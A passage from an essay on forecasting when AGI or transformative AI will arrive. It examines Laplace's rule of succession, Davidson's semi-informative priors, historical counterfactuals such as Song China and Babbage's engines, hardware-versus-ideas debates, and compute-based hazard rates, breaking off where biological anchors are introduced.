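In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson recommends starting the count of years when the event first becomes much more likely than before. The Gherkin, a London skyscraper, could not have collapsed before its completion in 2003, so earlier years are no evidence of how sturdy it is. Similarly, nobody in the Bronze Age could have built AGI. But most of the difference between 0.6% and 51% then comes from a judgment about when AGI became possible.

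The length of a trial is arbitrary too. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and gets a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten failed years and gets 11/21, or 52%. They have the same evidence and disagree only because the rule gives a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first trial, whether that trial lasts a year or a decade.

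Sevilla and Erdil solve this by treating the event as something that can happen at any moment, at an unknown rate. They look for a prior that stays the same whether we measure time in days or years. The one that does gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, so a rate between once a year and once in ten years is as likely as one between once in ten years and once in a hundred. If the event has never happened, this prior alone gives no usable answer, so they also divide Laplace's trials into ever shorter ones. If the event has not happened in T years, the chance that it does not happen in the next t years is then 1/(1 + t/T).

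This is the same formula as Gott's rule, and it gives a 51.4% chance of AGI by 2100, compared with 51.0% under the plain rule. The length of a trial hardly matters after 70 years, but it matters much more near the start. The plain rule gives an 83% chance of AGI in the first ten years with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The new formula removes this inconsistency, but it still gives high probabilities early on. After one year of AI research, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

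### Why Davidson rejects the plain rule

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it is too optimistic. Before the first trial, n is zero, so the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year. The scientists who founded the field at Dartmouth in 1956 should then have given even odds to AGI by the end of 1957. By the same reasoning, the Gherkin had a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. Even without knowing anything about AI or engineering, we know that ambitious projects rarely succeed in a year and that new buildings rarely fall down.

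Seventy years of failure do not fully correct this mistake. Under the plain rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it has not come so far, but a sensible person would have doubted it from the start. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes a related objection to the assumption that the first billiard ball is equally likely to stop anywhere. That assumption makes a chance of success between 0 and 0.0001 as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many real processes rarely succeed.

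Davidson therefore replaces the plain rule with a family of rules that have four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first attempt. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes* determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. The name comes from treating the prior as a set of imaginary earlier results. Laplace's rule has one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.
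- The *regime start-time* is the date from which failures count.
- The *trial definition* determines what counts as one attempt, such as a year or a given increase in research.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1/(N + n/v).

Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some general knowledge about technology but none about how AI works.

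With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, a start in 1956 and one trial a year, the chance of success in 2027 after 70 failures is 1/370. The chance of failing every year from 2027 through 2100 is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 442/443, which cancels to 369/443, so the chance that AGI arrives by 2100 is about 17%. Laplace's rule would give the same answer if there had been 298 more failures, as though people had been trying to build AGI since 1659.

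| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of AGI by 2100, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 6% |
| 1/3000 | 0.3% | 2% |

The record of failure has very little effect on the low figures. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, seventy failures reduce the yearly chance only to 1/1070. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely this century therefore cannot justify that view by pointing to decades of failed attempts. Within this framework, they must have already expected in 1956 that AGI would take many centuries.

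The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 1/100 and then sees a hundred failures. With a tenth of a virtual success, their estimate drops to 1/1100. Davidson thinks this is far too low, because a hundred failures in a row would have a 37% probability even if the true chance were 1/100 every year. With ten virtual successes, the estimate falls only to 1/110, which he thinks is too small a change for someone who was unsure to begin with. He prefers a value between a half and one. In the 1/300 example, half a virtual success lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 17% to 14%, and ten raise it to 21%.

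A low first-trial probability also makes the start date less important, unless the start is very early.

| Start of counting | Failures by 2026 | AGI by 2100, Laplace's rule | AGI by 2100, first-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 12,025 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 5000 BC | 7,025 | 1% | 1% |
| 5000 BC, early years weighted by population | 238 | 24% | 12% |
| 1650 | 376 | 16% | 10% |
| 1956 | 70 | 51% | 17% |
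| 2000 | 26 | 73% | 19% |

Davidson considers 1650 because philosophers were starting to describe reasoning as manipulating symbols around that time. Around 2000, a billion dollars could for the first time buy as much computing power as he thought a human brain might have.

The third row is his answer to anyone who wants to start in ancient times. Like Scott Alexander in his reply to deBoer, he gives ancient years less weight than modern ones. If each year is weighted by world population, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as 168 modern years. Weighting by economic growth gives 220, and weighting by the growth of French income per person gives 139. With these weights, starting seven thousand years ago no longer puts the estimated chance of AGI this century close to zero.

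### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability from four reference classes. He finds the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build most relevant. He lists 11 successful advances, which took a median of 75 years. If AGI were typical of them, the first-trial probability would be 1/76, and the chance of AGI by 2100 would be 34%. But this list leaves out projects that failed or are still going. His cautious estimate for this class is 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success within a century. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, and he thinks anything below 1/3000 is too pessimistic.

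The second class is a check on the first. If AGI deserves a fairly high probability because scientists are working on it, so do other transformative technologies under development. Davidson assumed there were ten such technologies in 2020 and expected fewer than one to succeed every twenty years. This gave him an upper limit of 1/100, though he puts little trust in the exact number.

The third class is technologies that transformed work and society. He assumes that history has had two such changes and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives an upper limit of 1/130. The fourth is famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians have solved about 1 in 170 a year. This class has the best data of the four, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

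Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more. Across his range, the chance of AGI by 2100 runs from 6% to 30%, so the forecast depends largely on which value one chooses, and the calculation is useful mainly because it makes that choice explicit.

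### Counting research or computing instead of years

Success is more likely in a year when thousands of people work on AI than in a year when ten do. The obvious correction is to treat each researcher's year of work as one trial. With the plain rule, this gave Davidson a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejects this definition because the number of researchers has grown so fast that most of the probability falls in a few decades, which implies more knowledge of the date than anyone had in 1956. The definition also doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

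A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post announcing the work, reached a similarly early date using Gott's reasoning. If the number of people working on a problem grows exponentially until they solve it, about half of them work on it during the last doubling. A typical AI researcher should therefore expect AGI within about one doubling, which takes less than seven years at 11% growth a year. Researchers in any earlier decade when the field was growing that fast could have used the same argument to predict the same short wait, and they would have been wrong.

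Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the AI research done so far. This follows from a standard model of growth in which each 1% of extra research improves technology by a fixed percentage. If research grows at a steady rate, every year has the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same forecast as before. AI research seemed to be growing at about 11% a year, so each year counts as roughly 2.6 years of growth at 4.3%.

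The 64 years to the end of 2020 then count as 164 trials and the next 16 years as 41. With the central first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 41/(299 + 164 + 41), or 8%, compared with 4% when each calendar year counts as one trial. The next 16 years contain 2.6 times as many trials, but the chance only doubles because faster growth also increases the number of past failures.

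His third definition is a 1% increase in the training compute of the largest AI system so far. To use it, he has to estimate how much computing is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while total research roughly doubled. A 44-fold cut is about 5.5 halvings, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. He also tries estimates based on the computing done by brains and by evolution. Averaging these approaches gives a probability of about 15% by 2036, because training compute was growing much faster than the number of researchers.

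### Davidson's results

Davidson combines the rules by giving each a starting weight, then shifting weight towards those that made the lack of AGI by 2020 less surprising. For example, equal starting weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 would by 2020 have become 7% on the first and 56% on the last. He also gives some weight to AGI being impossible, which the plain rule excludes.

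| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high case also starts most of the counting around 2000. Davidson says the weights are matters of intuition. Some combinations have odd effects. For example, if a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/10, the failures up to 2020 raise the chance that it is impossible to 67%. This forecaster, who was very optimistic in 1956, therefore gives AGI by 2036 a lower probability than one who started at 1/50.

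All these figures come from 2021 and, by design, leave out what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what experts expect. The central estimate would have been the same whether the best AI in 2020 was a chess program or a machine that could do half of all office work. He intended it as a starting point for people who would then consider such evidence.

In 2021 he thought this evidence made the near-term figures too high, because AI was still far from matching people at most tasks. According to Epoch AI, his central case gave AGI a 6% chance of arriving before 2030, nearly a third of the 20% chance it gave for arrival by 2100. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of it arriving by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. It had not, so his assumptions now imply 4.6%, before considering any evidence from actual AI systems.

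### Are the trials really alike?

The most basic criticism is that an invention's chance of success is not constant from year to year. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have almost no chance of success, and that the chance rises sharply once the necessary knowledge and materials exist. On this view, no year can be identified as the first real trial, so the first-trial probability is meaningless.

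Another reader replied with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials for the filament of his light bulb. Carbonized cotton thread would have worked if he had tried it first, so each material was like a lottery ticket. The critic answered that the search for a filament was only the last stage of the invention. Thousands of ancient Greeks could have worked for centuries without making an electric light. Humphry Davy had an incandescent lamp at the start of the nineteenth century, and inventors were patenting light bulbs about forty years before Edison's. A constant chance of success describes the search for a filament fairly well, but not the whole history of electric lighting.

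The critic is right about the history, but that may not justify lowering the forecast. If the last important requirement for AGI arrived recently, most of the 70 failures are irrelevant to the current chance per year, which is higher than Davidson's model implies. If something essential is still missing, the chance is close to zero until someone supplies it. The model averages over these possibilities instead of treating them separately.

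Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years the same as in the simple model. The yearly chance starts very low and overtakes the simple model's after 25 to 50 years, which leaves more of the probability for later years. If the simple model's first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred.

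This works only if we don't know how many achievements are still missing. Suppose we knew that three were missing in 2020, that they were unrelated, and that researchers had worked on each since 1956. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. By 2120, the chance of all three is 22%. But treating them as unrelated is a strong assumption, because a single advance can solve several problems at once. Evidence about what AI still can't do could change the forecast a great deal, and Davidson's framework excludes such evidence by design.

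### How much of the probability falls in this century

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and calendar-year trials, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2000, 20% in the twenty-first century, 12% in the twenty-second and 9% in the twenty-third. As with a known, constant hazard rate, this century gets the largest share mainly because it is the first full century after serious work began.

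The same model makes the present only slightly different from the future. If AGI has not arrived by 2126, the chance that it arrives in the following 74 years will be 14%, compared with 17% for our next 74 years. The model does make a large difference between the years after 1956 and all earlier years, which it excludes. That difference comes from Davidson's choice of start date, so the model cannot explain it.

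## Whether the transition could have come earlier

Davidson's rules give AGI some chance in every year since 1956 and no chance in any earlier year. People who doubt that the present is special can dispute that boundary. Some think the singularity has already happened. Others suspect that everything essential was in place in 1850, or even in the Roman Empire, and that only luck prevented the transition then. A more modest view is that AI needed computers, but that adequate computers existed decades before anyone had the right ideas.

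### A singularity in the past

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), holds that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and was over by the end of 1918, a view Shalizi calls a "semi-crank pet notion". Shalizi compares that period with what futurists expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, and nobody could predict where it would lead. It transformed daily life and ended old limits of distance and time. Markets and bureaucracies grew into vast systems for processing information, which operated without regard even for the people who ran them. The economic historian Brad DeLong takes up the idea but divides the change into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the pattern of modern life.

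How well the nineteenth century fits depends on the definition. It passes Karnofsky's test for the size of the change, since the Industrial Revolution is one of the two events that set the standard. It also does fairly well on unpredictability, since Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would always push living standards back down, shortly before Britain proved an exception. But the period does badly on verticality. Income per person in Britain grew by well under 1% a year until about 1830, so someone could have lived through the most important decades without seeing much growth. The period fails Good's definition completely, because people designed all the machines, even those that other machines helped to make.

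One objection, from a reply in The New Atlantis, is that if people can debate whether a singularity has happened, it cannot be the one believers hope for. That is true, but the change could still have been large. A reader commenting on the reply raises a better objection by quoting Vinge, who considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity.

Damien Sullivan, a contributor to the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, thought that superhuman intelligence already existed. He noted that a company can build a Boeing 747 even though no single person fully understands one. In the 1960s a huge organization formed to send people to the Moon, and it dissolved when nobody would keep paying for it. Sullivan concluded that the singularity either had happened or was under way, as a product of language, money, writing and law. Vinge recalled a similar remark from an AI conference in 1982. He was describing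 a gentle transition in which people and their machines gradually merge into something greater, and someone in the audience said that this version had happened centuries ago.

Companies can do things that no individual can, but they cannot manufacture more people. A firm that designs a better engine can hire engineers away from other firms, but it cannot use its profits to build a million new engineers. Economic growth stopped accelerating for the same reason, once higher output no longer led to more people. If firms are superhuman intelligences, then superhuman intelligence is not enough for an intelligence explosion, and Good's argument also requires minds that are cheap to copy.

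Another contributor, Mike Lorrey, thought that a singularity was only a horizon, which recedes as people approach it. He suggested that the internet was already beyond that horizon for someone living without modern technology. Vinge answered that "horizon" suited earlier changes, which human minds had been flexible enough to absorb. He expected a change more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a person, which nothing in the nineteenth century resembled.

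Shalizi's view that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity gives little support for assigning a low probability to a future transition. It implies that singularities do happen and that the last one began less than 300 years ago.

### Why it has not happened already

In his second post for CITP, Ed Felten promised a further challenge to believers in the Singularity, which was to explain, "consistently with their other claims, why the Singularity hasn't happened already". His next post was about measuring intelligence instead, and in January 2018 he postponed the challenge to a later post.

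People have long used tools to make better tools. Sullivan pointed out in 1998 that engineers use each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and that they might not be able to do so otherwise. By Felten's figures, computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades. If better machines lead to better machines, why has this process not already led to explosive growth?

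Believers can answer that the feedback has a threshold. Suppose that engineers improve their tools by 10%, that the better tools lead to a further gain r times as large, and that each later gain is r times the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains add up to 20%. If r is 0.9, they add up to 100%. If r is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last and the total grows without limit. As long as people do most of the designing, r can stay below 1, because better software does not produce more engineers. It could pass 1 when machines do nearly all of the work.

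An r below 1 is consistent with decades of fast but unexplosive progress. Anyone who expects an explosion has to explain what has kept r below 1 and why that will change. They should also expect some warning, because the total effect of each improvement grows fivefold as r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, well before any explosion.

### Rome, Song China and Babbage

Historians have long asked why some earlier societies did not industrialize. In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun when jets of steam escaped from it. The Romans also had gears and pumps with bronze pistons, and they built a flour mill with sixteen waterwheels at Barbegal in southern Gaul. These devices do not prove that a clever engineer could have combined them into a useful steam engine.

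But the first widely used steam engine, which Thomas Newcomen built in 1712, worked on a different principle from Hero's ball. Steam condensed inside a cylinder and left a partial vacuum, and air pressure outside pushed the piston down. Europeans learned about air pressure and vacuums only in the 1640s and 1650s. Newcomen's engine also burned so much coal that it made sense mainly at coal mines, where fuel was nearly free and the owners needed to pump out water. Rome had neither the physics nor a large coal industry. It also had no printing, so a discovery could easily be lost when the workshop that made it closed.

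Song China is a much stronger case. By the eleventh century it had printing, gunpowder, paper money, a population of around 100 million, and furnaces that smelted iron with coke. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that it produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, several times what England produced in 1700, though other scholars think the figure is very uncertain. A Chinese treatise written in 1313, soon after the dynasty fell, describes a water-powered machine that spun 32 threads at once.

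The Song also did not understand the physics of air pressure. Some of their other obstacles look more like bad luck. In 1127 invaders captured the north of the country, including much of the iron industry. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz notes that China's main coal deposits lay far from its richest region, the lower Yangzi, and that the northern mines were dry. Mine owners worried more about fires than floods, so they had little use for an engine that pumped water.

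The hazard rate of industrialization was therefore probably higher in 1100 than in 100, and may not have been tiny. A Chinese industrial revolution in the twelfth century might have brought computers by the fifteenth. But computers would still have come after industry, so people in that world would have reached the period of greatest danger or promise at the same stage of development as we have. The counterfactual gives us reason to think the calendar date was accidental, but not the order of events.

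Charles Babbage's work was closer to AI itself. From 1834 he designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take instructions from punched cards, hold numbers in a "store" and do arithmetic in a "mill". Its next step could depend on an earlier result, as in modern computers. Babbage lacked money, customers and perhaps patience, and he never built it. The British government had already spent about £17,000 on his simpler Difference Engine without getting a finished machine. Engineering precision was probably not the main obstacle, because in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating part of one of his difference engines, using tolerances that Victorian workshops could achieve, and it worked.

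Babbage hoped the Analytical Engine would do about one addition a second and one multiplication a minute. Training the Mark I Perceptron, a simple neural network from 1957, took 690,000 operations, according to Epoch AI's database of AI models. If half of these were multiplications, Babbage's machine could have done the work in eight months. So Victorians could have trained a neural network, if anyone had thought of one. But training GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took 1.9 × 10^21 operations, and the Analytical Engine would have needed 60 trillion years for that even at one operation a second.

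A working Babbage engine could have made AI arrive much earlier only if it had also sped up the development of electronics. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reports that calculating machines became about a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940. If Babbage's engine had run in 1840 and its mechanical successors had improved at that pace, they would have reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 10^14 instructions a second, in about 2027.

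One long delay was due to a missing idea. Inventors had electrical relays in the 1830s and George Boole had published his algebra of logic by 1854, but nobody ran a programmable relay computer until 1941, when Konrad Zuse did. His machine took most of a second to add two numbers, hardly faster than the one Babbage had planned a century earlier.

### Hardware or ideas

Once electronic computers existed, researchers disagreed about what else AI needed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Hans Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing machines were fast enough. McCarthy believed the field only needed some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, AI could have arrived in the 1970s had the right people happened to work on it.

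Moravec's own experience with robot vision had convinced him of the opposite. His 1998 estimate of the computing power AI needs starts from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. He expected computers of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

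Moravec then attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Funding had shrunk, and researchers used better technology to get cheaper machines for more people instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognize speech. If Moravec was right, most of the failures that Davidson counts before 1990 are weak evidence that AI is hard, because nobody had a machine powerful enough for AI to succeed.

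The brain estimate is rough. In the published comments on the article, Anders Sandberg noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the figure to 1 million to 10 million MIPS. But when he counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex, he got 10 billion MIPS. These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000, which is about 13 years of progress if computing power doubles every year.

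Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, raised a more basic objection. Progress had followed hardware in chess, vision and speech, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by a lack of knowledge, and faster machines might not help with those. Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's theory, the field should fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

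In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. If the same budget instead supports ten researchers with supercomputers, they have enough computing power by year 14. He doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, since much of the work is trial and error. Concentrating the money would therefore gain at most six years, even if hardware sets the pace of progress.

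A much larger budget would have gained more. In 1974 Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could connect a million chips and match the brain's power within about ten years. But he put that power at 10^12 operations a second at the time, so the machine would have been a hundred times too slow by his 1998 estimate of 10^14.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examine the usual form of the hardware argument, in which the right software follows within two decades of cheap human-level processing power. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains why they doubted this. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so 10,000 people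 working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten.

They also noticed that whether hardware or software is the obstacle affects how the transition would unfold. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will arrive early and run on the most expensive machine its makers can afford, leaving little money for extra copies. Its effects will then grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the limit, the transition would come late and very suddenly, because hardware keeps improving until someone finds the missing idea. With computing power doubling every 18 months, a 15-year wait would let the makers run about a thousand copies for the original price of one.

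Recent AI looks much more like the hardware-limited case. According to Epoch AI, Google trained a large model on 800 processors in 2016, and xAI used 200,000 for Grok 4 in 2025. Companies would hardly buy so many chips if they lacked only ideas. The transition could still be sudden. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots. A developer with such a computer could run a thousand copies as soon as training finished, even if hardware had been the obstacle until then.

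### What older supercomputers could have trained

Whether AI could have come decades sooner depends partly on how long older computers would have taken to train recent models. The fastest computer of 1997 was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories. TOP500's *ASCI Red*, an entry in the ranking of the world's fastest computers, gives the machine's measured speed as 1.338 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^21 operations would have taken about 24 years.

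CamemBERT, a French language model from 2019, is close to that size at 8.3 × 10^20 operations. The table uses Epoch AI's training figures and assumes each computer runs at full speed throughout, which no real training run achieves. The last column is for Japan's K computer, the world's fastest in 2011. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives its speed as 10^16 operations a second.

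| Model | Year | Training operations | Time on ASCI Red (1997) | Time on the K computer (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1997 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 24 seconds | 3 milliseconds |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 4 days | 47 seconds |
| Transformer | 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 64 days | 12 minutes |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5 months | 30 minutes |
| CamemBERT | 2019 | 8.3 × 10^20 | 20 years | 23 hours |
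| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 45 years | 2 days |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 7,300 years | 1 year |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 500,000 years | 67 years |

The upper rows support the view that ideas were the obstacle. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won much of the field over to neural networks in 2012, would have taken only four days to train on ASCI Red, the best machine of 1997. The original Transformer, whose design underlies most later language models, would have taken about two months. ASCI Red also had enough memory. *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, by Mattson and Henry, gives the figure as 594 gigabytes. Even GPT-2, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, needs only about 24 gigabytes for training if each number takes 16 bytes.

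But somebody would have had to use a machine meant for nuclear weapons research to train a neural network that few people believed in. They would also have needed the training data, which nobody could have assembled in 1997. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which other researchers had collected from the web and paid online workers to sort. GPT-2 learned from about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

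The table also counts only the final training run, and researchers find a good design by trying many bad ones. A thousand full-sized trials would have taken ASCI Red 175 years for the Transformer and 11 years for AlexNet. These figures are probably too high, because researchers can test many ideas on smaller models, but they show why ideas and hardware are hard to separate. The same issue arises in forecasts of AI progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI systems that improve AI software could set off an intelligence explosion without more hardware, or whether they would run short of computing power for experiments.

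The lower rows of the table leave much less room for an earlier arrival. GPT-4 was out of reach in 2011, when training it with the methods its developers used would have taken 67 years on the K computer. A 44-fold saving in computing, like the one OpenAI found in image recognition, would have cut that to a year and a half. On these figures, perfect foresight about methods might have brought today's kind of AI forward by about a decade. The table doesn't rule out a completely different method that needs far less computing, but McCarthy's followers looked for one for decades without finding it.

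### What the absence of an earlier transition shows

In his replies to Hanson, Moravec gave another reason to think the ideas could not be too hard to find. He noted that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including the failures, and that engineers had already repeated much of its work.

Shulman and Bostrom find a gap in this argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone able to wonder about it would live on a planet where it did. Our own evolution therefore cannot, by itself, show that intelligence is easy to produce. Engineers in the past also could not have copied evolution by brute force instead of working out the ideas. To finish simulating the nervous systems involved within a year, a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. At the rate of progress the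 paper assumes, reaching that level from the speed of the K computer would take between 100 and 190 years, although clever shortcuts might greatly reduce this.

Hanson gives an example of how a record of success can mislead. People each have an hour to open five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, but we hear only from those who succeed. They typically spend about 15, 17 and 19 minutes on the three hardest locks, so nobody could tell from their times that one of these locks was a hundred times harder than another.

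We can extend Shulman and Bostrom's reasoning about evolution to technology. Anyone who asks when AI will arrive lives in a society that has already had an industrial revolution, so ours is weak evidence that industrialization was likely. Rome and Song China, which did not industrialize, may be more typical of promising societies. The selection effect could also make an early transition look less likely than it was. If a transition in 1970 would have replaced humanity or changed it beyond recognition, then only histories without one contain people asking in 2026 why it has not happened.

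Suppose the hazard rate for a transition has been 0.1% a year since 1956 if AI is hard, and 3% a year if it is easy. The chance of 70 years without a transition is 93% if AI is hard and 12% if it is easy. Normally, 70 uneventful years would favor the hard hypothesis by a Bayes factor of about 8. But if we apply the self-sampling assumption, as MacAskill did, to a reference class that contains only people who live before a transition, everyone in that class sees an uneventful past under either hypothesis. The Bayes factor is then 1, and the past doesn't help us choose between them.

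Other ways of reasoning, such as the *self-indication assumption*, restore the evidence. Under this assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. About eight times as many histories reach 2026 without a transition if AI is hard, so the factor of 8 returns. Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right. The choice hardly matters for Davidson's central estimate, because the failures since 1956 barely change it. It matters much more to someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easy and has changed their mind only because it has not arrived.

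The effect can explain why a transition is missing from our past only if that transition would have left no one to ask about it. Farming and industry left plenty of people who could ask, so the effect does not bias what we infer from the long wait before each.

Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that selection does not distort. Octopuses and crows evolved memory and tool use separately from our ancestors, which suggests that those abilities are not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Farming also seems not to have been extraordinarily hard to develop, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently within a few thousand years. Industrialization happened independently only once, but that does not show that it was very unlikely, because it spread from Britain so quickly that no other society had time to industrialize independently. The first human-level AI might leave even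 less time for anyone to develop a second independently.

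## Whether rapid growth in computing makes these decades the likeliest

If a lack of computing power held AI back for most of its history, the growth of computing power should be a good guide to when the transition will come. This leads to the strongest argument for singling out the 2020s and 2030s:

1. The training compute needed for transformative AI lies somewhere in a wide but bounded range.
2. This century crosses that range unusually fast, and these decades fastest of all.
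3. The crossing must slow down once companies run short of money, electricity and chips.

If all three premises hold, the hazard rate was low before training runs reached the range, is high now and will soon fall. That would explain why the transition did not happen in 1990 and why it might be less likely per year in 2050 than in 2030.

### The calculation

Suppose training transformative AI requires between 10^24 and 10^40 operations, and the requirement is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude (factor of ten) in between. The range spans 16 orders of magnitude, so each has 1/16 of the probability. If the largest training run grows by g orders of magnitude in a year, the chance of passing the requirement that year is g/16. That chance is 4.1% if g is 0.65 (about 4.5-fold annual growth) and 0.9% if g is 0.15 (about 1.4-fold). These percentages are only illustrative, since the range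 and the even spread are assumptions.

They are also shares of the original probability, not hazard rates. Each training run that fails to produce transformative AI rules out the part of the range up to its size, which makes the rest more likely. If the largest run so far used 10^x operations, 40 − x orders of magnitude remain, and the hazard rate is g/(40 − x). The table assumes that the largest run reaches 10^27 operations in 2027 and that growth slows at 10^30.

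| Largest run so far | Rough date | Orders of magnitude a year | Share of the original probability | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2022 | 0.65 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 10^27 | 2027 | 0.65 | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| 10^30, just before the slowdown | 2031 | 0.65 | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| 10^30, just after the slowdown | 2031 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 10^33 | 2051 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 10^36 | 2071 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 3.8% |
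| 10^39 | 2091 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 15% |

The drop in 2031 does not depend much on the even spread. Growth slows by a factor of 4.3, so the hazard rate falls unless the next order of magnitude is more than four times as likely to contain the requirement as the last one. The rise late in the century is less meaningful because, like the deadline of ten centuries in the earlier example, it comes from assuming that the requirement cannot be above 10^40. If we allow a 10% chance that the requirement is higher, the last figure falls from 15% to about 5%.

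Even on these assumptions, the transition will probably come after the slowdown. The years from 2027 to 2031 cover 3 of the 13 remaining orders of magnitude, and so 23% of the probability. The other 77% is spread over the following 67 years. Each year just before the slowdown is therefore more likely to bring the transition than any year for a long time afterward, but there are few such years.

### Biological anchors

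The range comes from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Nobody knew how much training compute transformative AI would need, so she based her guesses on biology. She called these guesses *biological anchors*:

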